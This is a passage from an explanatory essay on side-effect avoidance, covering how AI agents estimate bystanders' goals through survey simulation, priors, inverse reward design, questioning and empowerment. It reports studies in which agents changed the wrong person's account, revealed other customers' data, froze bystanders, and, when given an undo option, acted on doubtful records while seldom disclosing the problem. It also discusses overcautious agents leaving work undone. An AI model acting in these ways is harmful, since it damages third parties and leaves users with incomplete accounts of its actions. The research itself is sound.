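| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale. The full profiles hardly improved accuracy, but they helped the model tell people apart. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, a model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given full profiles might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows who answered higher. That could help an agent decide which of two colleagues would mind more if it moved a file, though the agent could still misjudge how much either would mind.

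Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave their best overall results, with a correlation of only 0.23. In the study of party differences, GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated more than the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. However, it answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

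Fine-tuning is a more promising way to reproduce the spread of answers. Bafna and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the answers of just 85 residents from an earlier survey, which raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the real 0.10. After fine-tuning, the rough calculation above would give an estimate of 8.9% for a goal that 10% of people have, and the glue would be safe by a wide margin.

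But simulated answers can vary as much as people's do and still be distributed differently. The fine-tuned models' answers differed detectably from people's on at least 21 of the 22 questions, and the simulated residents still walked far too often. Fine-tuning did not improve Peng and colleagues' twins overall. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Statistical Realism of LLM-Generated Social Science Data*, tested 15 models against seven surveys and found preliminary evidence that training on data from the same domain makes simulated populations more realistic. An agent in a workshop would need comparable data about the people who use workshops.

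The wording of the prompt matters here, as it did in the restaurant test. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models were severely sensitive to wording and predicted subgroups poorly.

### Survey answers and goals in a room

Surveys measure general opinions, while an agent needs to know people's goals in a particular room or computer system. Someone who supports stricter environmental laws may or may not want a particular pile of scrap wood kept. Surveys also supply the possible answers, whereas an agent must first think of the possible goals. Finally, a question about approval does not measure how many units of value somebody would lose.

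The evidence on whether models predict opinions better than behaviour is mixed. In SimBench, models did better on opinions than on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They also did badly on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, often worse than a uniform distribution, so they may miss goals that people are reluctant to admit. In Baltimore, the simulation's rankings were more accurate for questions about behaviour and experiences than for questions about attitudes. The behaviour questions covered everyday habits such as driving and taking the bus, which may be easier to predict from a person's other answers.

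Predicting people's goals in a workshop is probably like predicting answers to the Baltimore questions with the largest errors. These questions were about people's particular circumstances and plans, such as how many neighbours they knew by name and where they would go if they moved. The simulation also estimated that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, when 38% had. An agent deciding whether to leave a window open needs this kind of local information.

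The simulation also overstated how much residents know. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. An agent with the same bias might assume that a bystander knows where the spare key is, and so underestimate the harm of taking the key on the hook.

These studies are therefore better evidence of what kinds of errors to expect in a new setting than of how large those errors will be. The users of one workshop or shared computer are not a random sample of the public, and what they want may depend on arrangements that nobody has written down. For example, a company's old log files might matter only to the one employee who has to produce them for an audit, and a model that knew public opinion perfectly could still assign almost no probability to the goal of keeping them.

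## The risk of protecting only expected goals, and possible remedies

If an agent gives zero probability to the goal of keeping a company's old log files, it can delete them without penalty, because zero times any loss is zero. The worst-case rule of Alamdari and colleagues also leaves out goals with zero probability. More evidence doesn't help, because under Bayes' rule a prior of zero stays at zero, even if an employee opens the files every morning.

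The agent protects a goal with a small positive probability only if the loss would be large enough. With a caring coefficient of 1, the agent spares something when the probability times the loss exceeds what it gives up by sparing it, which is 1 unit in the workshop. The loss must therefore exceed about 1.7 units for a goal with a probability of 0.6, and 100 units for one with a probability of 0.01. The sculptor's goal has a probability of 0.001, so the loss would have to exceed 1,000 units, which is five times what the sculptor stands to lose.

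The agent needs a lot of data to justify such a low probability. The wood is worth keeping if more than 0.5% of visitors are sculptors. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the agent would have to see about 600 visitors in a row without a sculptor. After 100 such visitors, the true share could still be 3%, which would make the expected loss 6 units.

### People who leave few traces

Shah and colleagues would infer people's preferences from the current state of their environment. When several people share an environment, its state mostly reflects the wishes of those who had the power to change it. Suppose an apprentice would like the workshop's tools on a lower rack, but the owner doesn't let apprentices move them. The tools would stay where they are whatever the apprentice wanted, so their position is no evidence of the apprentice's preference.

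An agent that doesn't know about this rule will draw the wrong conclusion. If it assumes anyone who minded would have moved the tools with probability 0.9, then unmoved tools are ten times as likely if the apprentice doesn't mind as if they do. Its estimate of the probability that the apprentice minds falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and it expects bolting the rack to the wall to do little harm. It would make the same mistake about someone who joined last week and hasn't had time to move anything.

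The agent can correct for this by estimating how much opportunity each person had to change things, as with the vase that Alice never passed. But the correction only returns the agent to its prior, so how well it protects these people depends entirely on how good the prior is. A prior from a language model may protect them poorly, because such models' answers vary too little and tend to leave out unusual goals.

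Sometimes the bystander's lack of power is physical. In one of the simulated rooms that Yang and colleagues used to study assistants, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could move any box, but it learned to leave this one in place because the user never needed to go to that corner. An agent that later searched the room for traces of the bystander's goals would find no sign that the bystander had wanted to leave the corner.

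### People the agent cannot see

Bystanders can also be missing from the agent's information. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI agents that change records for a user. They adapted tau-bench, a standard test in which a language model handles requests from simulated customers of an online shop. The shop's lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request.

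When the lookup returned this other customer first, 13 language models changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that person's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models, tested on fewer tasks, changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

The agents had no side-effect penalty, but one might not have helped. They believed that the account belonged to the user, so they would have predicted that its owner wanted the change. A better distribution over the user's goals would not have corrected this mistake about ownership.

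Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any agent. If everything the agent may read looks the same whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act before asking its first question in both cases, because its choices can depend only on what it reads. The same reasoning applies to a workshop whose only sculptor is away for the summer. If that workshop looks exactly like one that no sculptor uses, no method of inference from the room can protect the wood in one and clear it in the other.

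Revealing that another person exists helps some agents more than others. In a separate test, a user asked to cancel a flight reservation under a name that matched two bookings. When the search showed one booking and reported a total of two, 23 of 36 earlier models cancelled the visible one more than half the time. Only 6 did so when the search listed both. The newest models always opened the second booking and never cancelled when the search indicated that it existed, but they cancelled in at least 93% of runs when it didn't.

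Making bystanders visible can harm their privacy, as the results for four versions of the shop's lookup show. These figures come from the 13 earlier models, with a user who could give their street address if asked. For the first three versions, they average over the order of the two customers:

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
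| First match only | 13% | 46% | 38% |
| Every match | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 1% | 8% | 65% |
| Nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The third version was less safe than it looks, because the agents often read out both addresses to find out which account was right. In doing so, they named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could happen. The last version avoids both harms by design, and the agents completed as many tasks with it as when there was only one customer.

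### Goals that arise later

Considering only the next visitor's goals can also be too narrow, because permanent changes affect everyone who comes afterwards. Suppose each visitor independently has a 0.001 chance of being a sculptor, a sculptor loses 200 units if the wood is gone, and keeping the wood means a total loss of 1 unit for the agent. For a single visitor, the expected loss from throwing the wood out is 0.2. For six visitors, the probability that at least one is a sculptor is about 0.006, and the expected loss is 1.2. An agent that looks six visitors ahead therefore keeps the wood, even though its beliefs about each person haven't changed.

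Alamdari and colleagues' formula allows this, because each value function may combine the values of several people. But looking further ahead helps only with goals that already have some probability. If nobody has yet thought of making sculptures from scrap, records of past visitors will not include that goal, and the agent's list may not include it either.

### The agent's own changes

After an agent has worked somewhere for a while, some of what it observes results from its own actions. Suppose the scrap heap would be in its corner 90% of the time if sculptors used the workshop, and 50% of the time if they didn't. An empty corner is five times as likely without sculptors. Now suppose the agent clears the heap on its user's instructions, forgets doing so, and checks the corner once a month. If it treats each check as independent evidence, a probability of 0.01 that sculptors use the workshop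 falls to 0.00008 after three checks. But the agent emptied the corner itself, so the first check provides no information about sculptors.

If the agent kept a log of its own actions, it could avoid the simplest form of this mistake by treating them as known events when it reconstructs the past, just as RLSP allows for dust that settles by itself. However, it would also need to know what other automated systems had changed, and the operators of those systems may not share their logs.

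A log is also not enough when people react to the agent. A sculptor who finds the heap gone may stop coming, and that absence is a real human choice that the agent caused. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports a simple version of this in simulation. A person was surrounded by heavy blocks, and an assistant moved blocks while trying to infer which square the person wanted to reach. Sometimes the assistant put a block on that square. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made any more progress.

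### Mixing in a broad distribution

The most direct remedy is to mix the learned distribution P with a broad one, U, which covers many more goals:

P_mix(g) = (1 − ε) · P(g) + ε · U(g)

Here ε is a weight between 0 and 1. Every goal that U covers now has a positive probability, so later evidence can raise that probability. If ε = 0.1 and U is uniform over 100 goals, a goal that P leaves out has a prior of 0.001. Evidence that is 100 times as probable under this goal as under the others raises its probability to about 0.09.

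In the workshop, a small ε is not enough to save the wood:

| ε | Expected loss from taking the key | Expected loss from throwing out the wood | What the agent spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | Key |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.38 | Key |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.10 | Key and wood |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.82 | Wood |

The agent keeps the wood only if ε exceeds about 0.44, where the expected loss from not keeping it reaches 1 unit. At that weight, taking the key still has an expected loss of 3.4, so the agent leaves the key too. Above about 0.85, the agent starts taking the key because the broad distribution has diluted the evidence that someone needs it.

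The mixture also limits how much any one person can lose. Let ℓ(g) be the loss for goal g, and let L be the expected loss under the mixture. If no loss is negative, L is at least as large as the contribution of goal g alone, which is at least ε · U(g) · ℓ(g). Therefore

ℓ(g) ≤ L / (ε · U(g))

Suppose the agent accepts an expected loss of at most 1 unit. With ε = 0.1 and 100 equally weighted goals, the bound allows a loss of up to 1,000 units for any one goal, which is too loose to protect the wood. With 10,000 goals, it allows up to 100,000 units. To guarantee that nobody loses more than 200 units, ε must be at least 0.5 with 100 goals, and with more than 200 goals even a fully uniform distribution (ε = 1) can't guarantee it. For the Minecraft assistant, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, such a bound would be meaningless.

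The bound also requires the harm-only rule, because under the average rule one person's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose clearing the wood frees floor space worth 1 unit to a cabinet-maker. With ε = 0.5, the expected loss to sculptors is 1.1 and the expected gain to cabinet-makers is about 0.3, so the net loss is only 0.8 and the agent throws out the wood. Under the worst-case rule, the size of ε doesn't matter as long as it is above zero.

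A designer can let ε shrink as the agent observes more people. One simple method starts every goal with a count of one and adds one each time the agent meets somebody with that goal. With 100 goals and n people observed, this is the same as setting ε to 100/(n + 100). The agent would keep the wood until it had seen 100 people without meeting a sculptor. This is reasonable if those people are typical of everyone the agent will affect, but it fails for people the agent never observes.

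### Noticing that no listed goal fits

Updating by Bayes' rule does not reveal when every listed goal is wrong. Suppose the visitor who only wanted to open a window can walk to the key hook, the scrap heap or the window, and the agent's list contains only the cabinet-maker and the sculptor. Each prefers their own destination by 2 units and is indifferent between the others. With β = 1, each would walk to the window with probability 0.11, so four walks to the window leave the odds between the two goals unchanged.

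*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this problem by inferring β together with the goal. If the visitor chose at random, with β = 0, each walk to the window would have probability 1/3. Four such walks are about 96 times as probable under random choice as under either goal with β = 1. When the inferred β is low for every listed goal, the agent has reason to suspect that the true goal is missing from the list.

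Bobu and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that carried a cup. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people guided the arm away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it generally had low confidence in every explanation.

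The robot can then stop and ask, ignore the input or fall back on its prior. In a second study, 12 people physically corrected the arm while it was moving. Some of them corrected the angle of the cup, which the robot also had no feature for. The standard method wrongly treated these corrections as preferences about the table, while the new method made significantly smaller errors. When the robot did have the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

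The method can fail when a person's real goal is not on the robot's list but a listed goal happens to fit their behaviour. From a different starting position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from people's bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider more kinds of goals, because one of them will usually explain a short piece of behaviour fairly well. A longer list therefore leaves out fewer goals, but makes it harder to notice when the real one is missing.

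A low β is also ambiguous. The person could be tired or confused, or the observer could misunderstand the environment, as Uchiyama (2026) suggests in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*. Someone who has never heard of a postal service can't explain why people put letters in a box. Uchiyama proposes that such failures prompt people to look for ways the environment works that they don't yet know about. An agent could do the same, but it would have to test its ideas by experiment, which could cause new side effects. None of this helps when there is no behaviour to explain, as with a bystander who has yet to arrive.

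### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent can also act cautiously where its knowledge runs out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

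P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

In the paper's main example, the designer trains a robot on a map with dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Because the training map had no lava, the robot would have behaved the same there whatever value the reward put on lava. The posterior therefore includes rewards under which lava is harmless and others under which it is terrible. The robot samples rewards from the posterior and chooses the route whose worst result across the sample is best, so it goes around the lava. This worked even when the robot had no sensor category for lava and saw only unfamiliar readings.

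The designer's list of bystanders' goals could play the role of the written reward. A list written for a woodworking shop is weak evidence about what people want in a room with a kiln, so the agent could be more careful there.

This caution has several drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had never seen a giant pot of gold, it would avoid one as readily as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing states whose possible rewards have low variance, but good surprises increase variance just as bad ones do.

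The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the designer scores one option as zero under every possible reward, the robot will choose it unless some alternative scores above zero under all of them. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the starting state the zero point, a very uncertain robot tended to stay where it was.

Worst-case planning does not restore missing goals either. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it considers only the rewards it samples. In the workshop, a sample of 1,000 goals from the learned distribution has a probability of about 0.63 of including the sculptor's goal, compared with about 0.1 for a sample of 100.

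### Asking before acting

The agent could ask whether anyone needs the wood. But if it uses the learned distribution to decide whether to ask, it will rarely ask about goals whose probability it underestimates. Without asking, it throws out the wood, which saves 1 unit and causes an expected loss of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. With a truthful answer, it would throw out the wood unless the visitor was a sculptor, and its expected gain would be 0.999. The question is therefore worth about 0.2 units, and the agent won't ask if the penalty for interrupting someone is larger than that. The question would be worth 0.99 units if the agent gave the sculptor's goal a probability of 0.01, and nothing if it gave that goal a probability of zero.

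The agent should therefore ask bystanders what they need when something other than the learned probabilities gives it reason to, such as a change that would be hard to reverse or behaviour that no listed goal explains. An open question like "Does anyone need anything from this heap?" can reveal a new goal, whereas "Are you building a cabinet?" can only confirm one the agent already has in mind.

Asking a question helps only if the answer distinguishes between the possibilities. In Zhao and colleagues' shop, the two newest models changed records 14 times after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that singled out one. The agents could also ask only the user, and users don't necessarily know what other people need.

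If the people affected are absent, the agent can make its change reversible and leave a notice. For example, it might move the wood to a shed for a month and put a sign in the corner. Zhao and colleagues likewise accept an uncertain action if the agent tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo it. However, the option to undo made some agents more willing to take risks. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models this option, 12 acted on a record that might have been the wrong one, and 11 of those 12 disclosed the problem in at most half of the cases.

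### Protecting what people can do

Other researchers avoid lists of goals by measuring how much a person can affect, using a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, or the most one could learn from the outcome about what the person chose to do. When actions have predictable results, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach.

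Du and colleagues compared an assistant that increased the trapped person's empowerment with one that inferred their goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached their goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

| Assistant's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates including the true one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
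| Infers the goal, two candidates without the true one | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, every square a candidate | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable with a short, correct list. Leaving out the true goal led to worse results, but listing every square was slightly worse still, because the assistant could not tell the candidates apart well enough to keep blocks off the true goal. Broadening the list therefore does not guarantee safety.

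In another test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated co-pilot. They succeeded 33% of the time when the co-pilot's training included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. But if this measure had too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the players and kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft has more options than one that has landed.

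An assistant that empowers its user can still harm a bystander. In Yang and colleagues' test rooms, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that helped with the user's inferred goal reduced it in 49% to 96% of layouts.

The two methods differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, with rates of 27% and 96%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to prevent those movements.

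Another possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In tests on 106 layouts where rewarding only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic for people it has never met.

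Even a perfect measure of empowerment might not protect the wood scraps. Suppose a visitor could put the workshop into 1,050 distinguishable arrangements with the scraps and 1,000 without them. Throwing out the scraps reduces empowerment by only 0.07 bits. If taking the key leaves the visitor with ten possible states outside the door instead of 1,000, the reduction is 6.6 bits. Empowerment protects the key without any list of goals, but it doesn't account for the scraps being irreplaceable to a particular person.

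### The case for a realistic distribution

If the learned probabilities are right, protecting the wood is a mistake. Over 1,000 visits, the agent would give up 1,000 units to spare one sculptor a loss of 200. The workshop's owner and most of the other bystanders might reasonably prefer a tidy floor.

Broad protection interferes more with the agent's task as the number of imaginable goals grows. Suppose the agent has to clear 50 pieces of rubbish, and each piece has one listed goal that would lose 200 units if the piece were removed. Even if nobody has any of these goals, an agent with ε = 0.6 and 100 listed goals calculates an expected loss of 1.2 per piece, so it leaves all 50 on the floor. The same excessive caution stops an agent from using up a battery that someone wanted it to use.

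The mixture makes most sense if ε is the probability that the learned distribution is useless and the broad one is better. Setting ε to 0.44 then means having little confidence in the learned distribution. That may be right for an agent's first day in an unfamiliar building, but it is hard to defend after years of good records about everyone who works there.

A less uniform U can protect the wood with a much smaller ε. If U gives the sculptor's goal a probability of 0.1, because the scraps are irreplaceable and sculptors have had little chance to leave traces, then an ε of just over 0.04 is enough. To choose such a U, someone has to decide which losses would be severe and permanent, and whose wishes the data are likely to have missed. The people most at risk are often the best ones to ask.
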